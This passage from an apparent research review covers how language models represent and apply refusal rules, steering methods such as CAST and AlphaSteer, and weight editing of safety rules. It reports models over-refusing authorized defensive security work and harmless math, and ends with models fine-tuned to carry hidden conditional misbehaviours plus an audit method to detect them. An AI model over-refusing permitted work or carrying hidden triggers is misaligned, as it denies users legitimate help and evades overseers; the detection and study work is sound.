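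Different directions can trigger the same action. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 2, and the second coordinate determines whether the refusal reads "this is harmful" (if positive) or "I don't understand" (if negative). The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.28. But adding three times either one to an activation at (0, 0) raises the first coordinate to 2.4, so the model refuses both times, with different reasons.

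Gemma's steered refusals fit this picture. Joad and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons that the steered models gave for refusing harmful prompts. The table shows the most common result for five of the vectors:

| Source of the vector | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability (100%) | Safety (48%) | Safety (64%) |
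| Incomplete requests | Unclear request (76%) | Unclear request (60%) | No refusal (60%) |
| Requests for abilities it lacks | Inability (100%) | Unclear request (40%) | Inability (84%) |
| Help with crimes | Safety (88%) | Safety (92%) | Safety (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | Safety (100%) | Safety (88%) | Safety (100%) |

In one example about stealing money from an old lady, the vector for missing abilities made the model explain that it has no body. Because the vector produced that reason, a model's explanation can be poor evidence of the rule behind its refusal. The classification is also too coarse to show whether the vector for unqualified advice brings out a rule about advice, because refusals produced by that vector and by the crime vector are both mostly classified as "safety".

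The vectors could reflect the prompts' topics instead of the reasons for refusing. To check, Joad and colleagues rewrote safety prompts to keep their topics but elicit refusals based on a missing ability. The vector computed from the new prompts raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. For five other rewrites, the change in the number of refusals for the intended reason ranged from −3 to +7. The reason clearly matters in one case, but the experiment doesn't show that the vectors generally reflect reasons rather than topics.

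Joad and colleagues also removed each direction from Gemma's activations. No single one of the eleven accounted for more than 14% of refusals, so a vector can be enough to cause a refusal even if the model doesn't depend on it. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggested that the different kinds of refusal have much in common. The vectors for crimes and incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.40, but the two kinds shared 915 of the 1,000 features that best distinguished each from harmless requests. Some of this overlap may come from comparing ten of the eleven kinds with the same harmless prompts.

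### Trained refusals and written instructions to refuse

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions it takes to control refusal. It defines a behavior as t-dimensional if control improves up to t directions and then levels off, both when the directions are added to cause the behavior and when they are removed to stop it. The paper tests up to five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

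One direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen, directions computed by three methods all worked, which again suggests that several directions can control the same decision. In what the paper calls general refusal, the model was instructed to refuse every request. Even five directions didn't reliably control this behavior. Removing them had little effect on Llama's refusals and often made Qwen's text incoherent.

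The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang, Miehling and colleagues computed the two sets of directions differently. They computed the safety directions from activations on harmful and harmless requests, before the model had answered. They computed the general directions from activations at the ends of finished answers, which may represent what the model has just written rather than a decision to refuse. Five dimensions computed from a better position in the text might have worked.

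In a second result that avoids this problem, the safety direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests had little effect on refusals that followed from an instruction to refuse everything. Models may therefore follow written instructions to refuse partly through a different mechanism from the one that safety training produces. A rule such as "Refuse medical questions unless the user is a clinician" would often be a written instruction from a developer, so a monitor that measures only the safety direction could miss it.

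### When the model doesn't know

Models also decline questions because they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. In a template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", filling in an invented person's name makes the question unanswerable, while a real person's name makes it a privacy problem. Each of these two prompts has a matched control that the model should answer. Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

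They subtracted the controls' activations from those for the refused prompts, which gave one vector for each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also split each vector, scaled to length one, into a part along the direction halfway between the two and a perpendicular remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. This isn't additional evidence, because both lengths follow from the cosine c:

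shared part = √((1 + c)/2)

remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

With c = 0.75, these are 0.94 and 0.35.

A linear probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. One likely reason is that many of the unanswerable questions used to elicit knowledge refusals contain invented names. A probe can do well on these questions by detecting unfamiliar names, but that doesn't help it identify harmful requests.

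The parts specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in later layers. There, the part for knowledge refusals aligned with representations of uncertainty, and the part for safety refusals aligned with representations of safety and policy. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, the late signal can't have caused the refusal and more likely prepares the explanation. The facts behind the decision must have had their effect earlier, perhaps at the tokens of the request rather than at the last token of the prompt, which Son and colleagues studied.

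Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer because it has no reliable basis for doing so. They combined directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable math problems and false premises into one shared direction. Adding it made three models abstain on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a dataset they hadn't used to compute it. When they asked Llama who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the abstention direction made it reply that there was no record of such a person, while the safety-refusal direction made it reply that it couldn't provide the information.

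The two directions were only partly aligned and produced different stated reasons, but when Lim and colleagues pushed the models away from abstention, the models also stopped refusing most of the harmful requests in a separate test. Removing the overlap with the refusal direction weakened this side effect in two of the three models and eliminated it in none. Some of the effect may be general disruption from a large push. Even so, a developer who tries to make a model less hesitant about trivia could accidentally damage its safety rules, and the angle between the two vectors wouldn't be enough to predict this.

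### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Most of these comparisons can't separate a rule's condition from its outcome, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's mistakes, harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused, to separate the two. It checks whether the activations for these mistakes resemble those for refused harmful requests or those for answered harmless ones.

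At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmful requests resembled each other whether or not the model went on to refuse, but at the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

An appendix to the paper by Joad and colleagues also bears on this. They computed directions in Gemma from different combinations of harmful, harmless, refused and answered prompts:

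| One direction | Other direction | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.10 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmless | Refused harmful − answered harmful | 0.47 |
| Refused harmful − answered harmful | Refused harmless − answered harmless | 0.28 |

The usual refusal direction comes from comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. It is almost perpendicular to the direction from comparing refused and answered harmless prompts. The two should closely match if the usual direction contained only the decision to refuse, so it probably also contains a good deal of information about harm. The last row is harder to explain, because both of its directions come from comparisons that hold harmfulness fixed and vary only the decision. Perhaps the harmless requests that a model refuses differ from those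 it answers in other ways, such as sounding more dangerous.

To test the separation causally, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They interpret this as evidence that, of the two, only the harm direction changes the model's judgment.

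The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence about the judgment, because "No" is close to a refusal. The refusal direction also pushed the model toward "No" for a request about a bomb, where the right answer was "Certainly". So the direction may promote words of refusal whatever the question. Zhao and colleagues accept, in a discussion of their LessWrong post, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, that the direction may elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline.

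In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tried the same kind of test on newer models, with mixed results. The harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies. It reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies at first, but none in a stricter version that compared it with random vectors of the same length. The evidence from the model's mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence from steering. *HARC* (July 2026) also reports separable directions for harm and refusal.

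Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more uniform. This is consistent with the differences among the eleven kinds of refusal, since the largest of those were between safety refusals and other kinds. Zhao and colleagues' result suggests that researchers should look for a safety rule's categories at the tokens of the request, before the model has turned them into a decision. Artificial if-then rules showed a similar separation between a condition's truth value and the answer word.

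Zhao and colleagues also used this distinction to build a detector from the clusters of harmful and harmless requests. In Qwen2, it identified 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. A detector for refusal would have missed many of these requests because Qwen2 didn't refuse them.

### Which facts the decision depends on

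Since a model may represent a fact without using it, Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of OLMo-3-7B's moral knowledge affects its refusals. The test used 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgments. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the other, but only within a subspace that represents moral content. The table shows how much of the full patch's effect remained as this subspace grew:

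| Dimensions patched | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Patching a single harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, about as much as patching any of the larger moral subspaces. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on perceived harm but not on most of the moral content that the model uses for judgments. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral subspace.

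These numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal ran from −7 to 39 percentage points. In a related test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, so the patching experiment measured shifts along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, patching the moral subspace reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while patching harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Qwen2.5-7B was in between. Two models can therefore both have a refusal direction but base their refusals on different facts, so finding the direction isn't enough to identify the rule.

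The facts and the decision may also come from different stages of training. In the versions of OLMo released from before and after fine-tuning, the moral directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. The direction that separated refusable from acceptable requests before fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.16 with the final refusal direction. Fine-tuning seems to have created most of the refusal mechanism, using concepts the model already had. For a rule about clinicians, the model probably learned what a clinician is long before it learned to connect that concept to refusal.

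### The conditions of a privacy rule

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) comes closest to locating the separate conditions of a realistic rule. Whether it's acceptable to share a secret depends on the kind of information, who will receive it, and the terms on which the person disclosed it. Wang, Xiong and Shu varied these conditions one at a time, with five values each, and found a four-dimensional subspace for each condition that distinguished its values. In all four of their models, each subspace identified the values of its own condition almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the other two conditions fell to 20%, the same as guessing.

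This is the kind of structure an auditor would hope for, although the examples came from templates, so each subspace might partly detect particular words. The paper also argues that privacy as a whole isn't a single direction, but its evidence doesn't show this. On a separate benchmark, a linear probe, which is itself a single direction, reached an AUC of 0.84. The main direction of variation reached only 0.43, and three such directions reached 0.77, so the paper's first method chose a poor direction.

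Representing the conditions didn't make the model follow the rule. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios. If all the disclosures were in the other half, the model broke the rule in 85 of those 100 scenarios. A monitor that checked only whether the model recognized the recipient would have missed these failures.

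### Permitted professions and purposes

No study appears to have located a named exception to a refusal rule, such as a permitted profession or purpose, in a model's activations. The recipient in the privacy study is similar to a profession, but nobody has shown that its subspace turns off a refusal.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as classifying the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The task works much like an exception for a permitted purpose, because analyzing the question is allowed even if answering it might not be. By the sixth layer, a linear probe could identify the task with 99% accuracy, yet the model still refused some of these requests.

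The directions for these mistaken refusals differed from task to task. Their average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests at one of the layers where that direction was clearest. Mistaken refusals also took more dimensions to describe, though some of the extra dimensions may reflect differences between tasks. So the model represented the purpose of these requests, but that didn't reliably prevent a refusal. Maskey and colleagues didn't look for where in the model it should have prevented one.

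Behavioral evidence suggests that stating an exception can make a model more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or a defensive role and 11.6% of the others. Rewriting the first group of requests without these claims reduced refusals to 13.7%, so the difference wasn't only because those tasks sounded more dangerous. If we score a refusal rule as p − e, where e marks the exception, these models seem to have added e instead of subtracting it. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models associate such claims with people trying to trick them. The models were all from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

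A researcher could start looking for exceptions by asking the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) prompts models to state their policy for each of 45 categories of harm, with a blank for the exception. The stated exceptions are only candidates, because a model may describe a rule it doesn't follow.

To test one, we could write "refuse medical questions unless the user is a clinician" in the prompt and compare a clinician with a patient asking the same question. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the profession and the second the decision, with positive values for refusal. Subtracting the patient's activation from the clinician's might give (2, −2), which mixes profession and decision. To separate them, we would swap the outcomes, as in the experiment on if-then rules, by changing the rule to "refuse medical questions only if the user is a clinician". The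 same subtraction should then give (2, 2). The average of the two differences, (2, 0), isolates the profession, and half of the second minus the first, (0, 2), isolates the decision.

We would then patch only the profession from one prompt into the other. If the model uses this signal to apply the exception, patching the clinician's value into the patient's request should stop the refusal under the original rule and cause one under the reversed rule. If nothing changes, the model represents the profession there but uses some other signal to apply the exception.

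## Steering and editing a safety rule that has conditions and exceptions

Nobody has located an exception such as "unless the user is a clinician" inside a model, but a developer can build one with a program that reads the topic of a request from the activations and adds a refusal vector only when the rule requires refusal. Alternatively, the developer can change the weights so that the model follows the new rule without an extra program.

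### Adding a refusal vector only when a test passes

Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced the first approach, CAST, in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (September 2024). CAST uses a condition vector c, which represents a kind of request, and a behavior vector v, which produces a refusal.

To find c for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over all of each prompt's tokens and took the direction along which these averages varied most. They found v similarly, by comparing instructions followed by the start of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") with instructions followed by the start of an answer ("Sure! Let me").

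When a request arrives, CAST measures how closely the activation h at one layer lines up with c:

s = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

If s is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds αv at several layers for the rest of the answer. Otherwise it adds nothing. CAST chooses the test that best separates the training prompts by searching over layers, thresholds and whether s must be above or below the threshold.

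Lee and colleagues write s as the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, which simplifies to this formula. They also apply a squashing function to the projection in practice. The simplified s is the same whether h points along c or in the opposite direction. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the test for harm passed when s was below 0.048, so weak alignment with the "harmful" vector triggered the refusal. An auditor who found c but had not seen the code could easily conclude that strong alignment triggers it.

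The table shows how often three of the models refused, in percent:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. The steered results are good, but the harmless test prompts also came from Alpaca, so the test was easy.

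### Which parts are directions

Lee and colleagues also computed condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and planning crimes. For the rule "if the request is about hate speech or legal advice, refuse", the program runs two tests and adds v if either passes. For "if the request is not about legal advice, refuse", it runs one test and reverses the comparison.

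Rules with "not" also led models to refuse requests about topics missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware, because those requests didn't resemble the permitted topic either. Restricting a model to legal questions worked less well than restricting it to hate speech. Lee and colleagues found that the method worked better when the permitted topic was further in meaning from the others. They could remove refusals for one topic by subtracting v, but doing this while adding refusals for another often made the added refusals less reliable.

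Only c and v are directions. Ordinary code handles the threshold, the "or", the "not" and the decision to keep steering after the test passes. CAST is therefore evidence that topics and refusals have usable directions, but not that a whole rule has one. This is partly an advantage for developers, since code is easy to read and change.

### The clinician rule with two imperfect tests

The rule "refuse medical dosing questions unless the user is a clinician" needs one condition vector for dosing questions and another for clinicians. The program adds the refusal vector v if the dosing test passes and the clinician test doesn't. Otherwise it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. If the model already refuses clinicians' dosing questions, the program also has to subtract v when both tests pass.

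Suppose each test is right 95% of the time, whatever the true answer, and the two tests err independently. The program refuses a patient's dosing question only if both tests are right, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025.

| Request | Correct response | The rule fails if | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dosing, not a clinician | Refuse | Either test is wrong | 9.75% |
| Dosing, clinician | Answer | Only the clinician test is wrong | 4.75% |
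| Other topic, not a clinician | Answer | Only the dosing test is wrong | 4.75% |
| Other topic, clinician | Answer | Both tests are wrong | 0.25% |

The third row matters most because it covers most requests. If 200 of 10,000 requests from people who aren't clinicians are about dosing, the program correctly refuses about 180 of them. It also refuses about 465 of the other 9,800, so 72% of its refusals are mistakes.

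Each further exception adds a test that can fail. If clinicians are not allowed to ask about their own treatment, the program needs a third test. If it is as accurate as the others, the error rate on clinicians' permitted dosing questions almost doubles, from 4.75% to 9.3%, because a mistake in either the clinician test or the new one can now cause a refusal.

The errors probably wouldn't be independent either. A patient's medical jargon could trigger both the dosing test and the clinician test. A developer should therefore measure the clinician test's accuracy on dosing questions, where patients and clinicians write about the same subject. This will probably be hard for CAST, given its results on topics that were close in meaning. Even a perfect test would detect only what the user says about their profession, which may be false.

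### When the test meets unfamiliar requests

Two later studies found a much worse problem with CAST's test for harm, which classified math problems as harmful and triggered refusals. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied CAST to three models, and all three then scored 0% on two sets of math problems. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B had solved 81% of the easier set, GSM8K. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that CAST reduced math accuracy from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5-7B.

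Kwon and colleagues had chosen the layer and threshold with CAST's own search procedure. The method probably failed because the search only has to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions, and a math problem may resemble neither. Testing on Alpaca prompts, where refusal rates were low, did not reveal this problem.

In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from clusters of harmful and harmless requests, described in the previous section, had the opposite problem of missing many harmful prompts. Kwon and colleagues' own test, which averages over all layers, classified 89.5% of requests correctly in Llama and 92.0% in Qwen. An accuracy of 95% for each test in the clinician rule is therefore optimistic.

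### Letting the activation set the strength

AlphaSteer replaces the threshold with a matrix Δ and changes the activation by

h → h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues fit Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. They first find the directions along which harmless activations hardly vary, and allow Δ to respond only to those. For example, if harmless activations were (1, 0) and (3, 0) and a malicious one was (2, 1), Δ would ignore the first coordinate and map a second coordinate of 1 to r.

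The target is the same r for every malicious request, so the solution reduces to adding (a·h)r, where a is a fixed vector. Here r is the refusal direction, and a·h is the linear strength discussed earlier.

They tested this on seven kinds of jailbreak and on XSTest, whose safe questions touch on sensitive subjects and often cause over-refusal. All figures are percentages:

| Model and method | Jailbreaks stopped | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
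| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant refusal vector | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B, constant refusal vector | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CAST | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

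AlphaSteer stops most jailbreaks at almost no cost, so a linear strength works well for separating malicious requests from harmless ones. It is less suited to an exception. Write a request as (p, e), where p is 1 for a dosing question and e is 1 for a clinician. The model should answer a clinician's ordinary question, (0, 1), and a clinician's dosing question, (1, 1), so the shift must be zero for both. But a patient's dosing question is

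(1, 0) = (1, 1) − (0, 1)

and a linear shift that is zero for both terms on the right is also zero for their difference. The method would therefore leave the patient's request alone. It could follow the rule only if the activation had a separate feature for "dosing and not a clinician", or if it met the zero constraint loosely. CAST avoids this problem because a threshold isn't linear.

Kwon and colleagues instead steer only when the model is already inclined to refuse. They compute the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and a refusal vector at every layer, and steer if the average is positive. In Llama, the share of safe XSTest questions answered stayed at 93.6%, and refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The steering pushes toward refusal at first and then increasingly toward suggesting an alternative, so it mainly changed what the refusals contained. The share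 of responses to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, although 18% of the alternatives were unsafe, up from 8.6%. This method protects harmless requests well, but it can't add a rule that the model isn't already inclined to follow.

Kwon and colleagues also retested two other 2025 methods. SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to determine when to push toward refusal, raised Llama's refusals on one set of harmful requests from 93.5% to 99.6% but lowered the share of safe XSTest questions it answered from 93.6% to 78.8%. AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength using separate harm and refusal directions, left Llama's XSTest score about the same but reduced Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 7.4%. *GAPS* (2026) uses a finer condition that determines separately for each neuron whether to steer it.

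For models that also take images, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, steer only if the activation has a positive component along the refusal direction. Without a correction, this component was large for nearly any image, and steering in proportion to it at one layer of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of safe requests. They corrected this by subtracting the average activation for randomly colored images, which removes what images have in common. In the final method, the component only switches steering on or off, much like CAST's threshold. The steering strength depends only on the activation's distance to the nearer of two reference points, the average activation for accepted text prompts and the average for refused ones.

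### Different outcomes for different topics

All of these methods produce only refusal, but a policy may require a different response for some topics. *Learning to Steer* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for making a model refuse to help with illegal activities but recommend a professional for legal, financial and health questions. It trains a small network to predict a steering vector from the activation at the end of the request, so both the direction and the strength of steering can vary with the request.

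They tested it on LLaVA-v1.5, which takes both images and text. The table gives the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe (averaged over several cutoffs), and how often the model recommended an expert on the three professional topics:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Recommends an expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| One vector, for refusing harmful requests | 8.9% | 27.6% |
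| One vector, averaged over both kinds of rule | 16.1% | 32.9% |
| Predicted vector | 8.2% | 39.5% |

Averaging the two kinds of rule into one vector weakened the protection against harm, while the predicted vector did well on both. However, the predicted vector's lead over the averaged one on expert advice is small. The percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/76, which suggests a lead of five answers. Parekh and colleagues drew the test requests from the same twelve scenarios as the training data and didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

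The network is closer to a real policy than a single refusal vector is, but developers can't read the policy from it. To add an exception, they would have to retrain the network and then check what else had changed, whereas in CAST they can add one with one line of code.

### When a weight change matches an added vector

A developer may prefer to put the rule in the weights, especially if other people will run the model without the steering code. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with weight editing for a layer that computes Wh + b. Adding a vector v to the output is the same as changing b to b + v. Changing the matrix W to W + ΔW shifts the output by ΔWh, which depends on the input h. An added vector can reproduce this shift only if ΔWh is the same for every input that matters.

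Input-dependent steering can sometimes be built into the weights too. *WAQS* (2026) folds a steering map exactly into a model's weights, which is possible because the map consists of a matrix and a constant. A hard threshold like CAST's doesn't have this form, so the network would need extra neurons, or suitable existing ones, to compute it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering vectors into edits of individual parts of the weights.

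Exceptions get lost in the reverse conversion, from trained weights to a fixed vector. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from a LoRA adapter, a small trained addition to the weights. They calculate how each activation begins to change as they turn the adapter up from zero, then average this change over many inputs to get the steering vector.

The approximation has two sources of error. The activation may not change in proportion to the adapter's strength, and the change may differ between inputs. Kunda and colleagues prove that the average squared error from the second source is at most

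L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q is the fastest rate at which the change varies with the activation. For a formal tone, the change may be similar everywhere. For a rule with an exception, it has to differ between requests that are nearly identical. Suppose an adapter raises the refusal score by 2 for patients' dosing questions and by 0 for clinicians'. Averaged over equal numbers of each, the vector raises both by 1, and the exception is gone.

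Kunda and colleagues reduce the error by combining adapters with a method that penalizes variation between inputs. This makes sense for traits that should apply everywhere, but a conditional rule needs some of that variation because it should apply only when its condition is met.

Even steering that depends on the input can't reproduce every weight change. Adila and colleagues give the example of a block that outputs x + max(0, x), which is −1 for x = −1 and 2 for x = 1. Doubling the weight on the second term raises the output for x = 1 to 3 and leaves the output for x = −1 unchanged. Linear steering, which here multiplies the block's output by a constant, changes both outputs. It can also rescale the x term, which the weight change can't do. Training steering and weight changes together improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone.

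Putting a rule in the weights has the same side effects as steering. Xu and colleagues trained added vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes to make language models express traits such as power-seeking. With all three, stronger control made the trait more pronounced but the text less coherent or less relevant.

### Editing one exception

To edit a rule cleanly, a developer has to change one condition or exception and leave the rest alone. Researchers who edit facts in language models test this in a standard way, by checking whether the edit works on the original request (efficacy) and on rephrasings (generalization), and whether answers to other prompts stay the same (locality).

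Current editing methods struggle to make a change take effect (efficacy), hold when the prompt is rephrased (generalization) and leave other answers alone (locality), all at once. In *ALOE* (2026), a new editing method scored at least 0.955 for efficacy and 0.981 for locality in every test, but only 0.217 to 0.472 for generalization. In Qwen3-8B, the older method ROME was accurate on rephrasings, but its locality was at most 0.20. An edit to a safety rule would be nearly useless if it failed on more than half of all rephrasings, and dangerous if it disturbed most other answers.

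Rules are harder to edit than facts because they apply to cases that nobody has listed. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds tests of whether the model states the edited rule consistently as a formula, as a description and in examples, and whether it applies the rule correctly to new numbers. However, the edited rules are knowledge that the model recalls, not rules about when to refuse.

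*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) comes closer. Several parties share a public decision rule, and each can add private exceptions to a network as weight edits and later withdraw them. A structured search recovered a planted exception and changed none of the other parties' 248,832 decisions. When two language models wrote weight edits without this structure, both left out the same term of the rule. Their edits fitted every record of past decisions but gave wrong answers on 1,575 other inputs.

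The researchers could find those errors because the network has a fixed set of input fields and they could check every combination. Nobody can check every way a user might ask about a drug dose. The weight edits also had no clear advantage over a prompt. On 360 borderline cases, the edited network got 348 right, and a frontier language model given the public rule and the records got 347.

Exceptions are much easier to add to rules written outside the model. *AutoSpec* (2026) writes safety rules for AI agents as lists of conditions that must all hold, and adds an exception by appending "and not p", leaving the rest of the rule unchanged. The hard part is then deciding whether p is true, as with the clinician test in CAST.

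No study appears to have changed one condition or exception of a trained safety rule in a language model's weights and then tested the edit on paraphrases and near misses. Near misses are requests that resemble the edited case but should still get the old response. The condition may be the part to try editing first, because in Thavarasa and Sukumar's if-then experiments its signal stayed separate from the answer even when answers were several tokens long. But those experiments used rules in the prompt, not rules trained into the weights.

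A test of such an edit could extend the clinician exception to veterinarians. The user asks about a drug dose each time:

| User | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm a veterinarian" | Refuse | Answer |
| "I treat sick animals at the clinic I run" | Refuse | Answer |
| "My dog is sick" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "My sister is a veterinarian" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "I'm a doctor" | Answer | Answer |

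An edit that just made the model less likely to refuse dosing questions would pass the first two rows and the last. It would fail only the rows with the dog owner and the veterinarian's sibling.

### Near misses in audits of fine-tuned models

Researchers who study hidden behaviors already use near misses. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B to misbehave under narrow conditions, and included near misses in the training data to teach the models the exact condition. One model quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentions the books. Another gives politically slanted answers only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Like the clinician rule, this second condition combines a profession and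 a topic.

Fine-tuning can install a condition this narrow. The Harry Potter model gave the quotation on every prompt that met the condition and on no others. Earlier in training, it also gave the quotation on many prompts that didn't meet the condition, so a developer who stops training too soon could end up with a rule that is too broad.

To detect such behavior without knowing the condition, Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. The table shows the difference in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts:

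| Condition for the hidden behavior | Condition met | Near miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The two-part condition gave the smallest gap. From these scores, an auditor might notice unusual behavior around federal employees or policy questions, but would find it hard to tell that the behavior requires both.

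The high scores for some near misses help an auditor search for the real condition, since general prompts about Harry Potter lead toward it. They also suggest that a narrow change in behavior can spread to the activations of neighboring requests. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalized the Harry Potter model for differing from a clean model on near misses, the behavior appeared in only 43% of the cases where it should have and in 6% of those where it shouldn't have. They tried this with only one behavior. If the result holds for safety rules, an edit to one exception may have to change how the model represents similar requests, even those it should still handle the same way.
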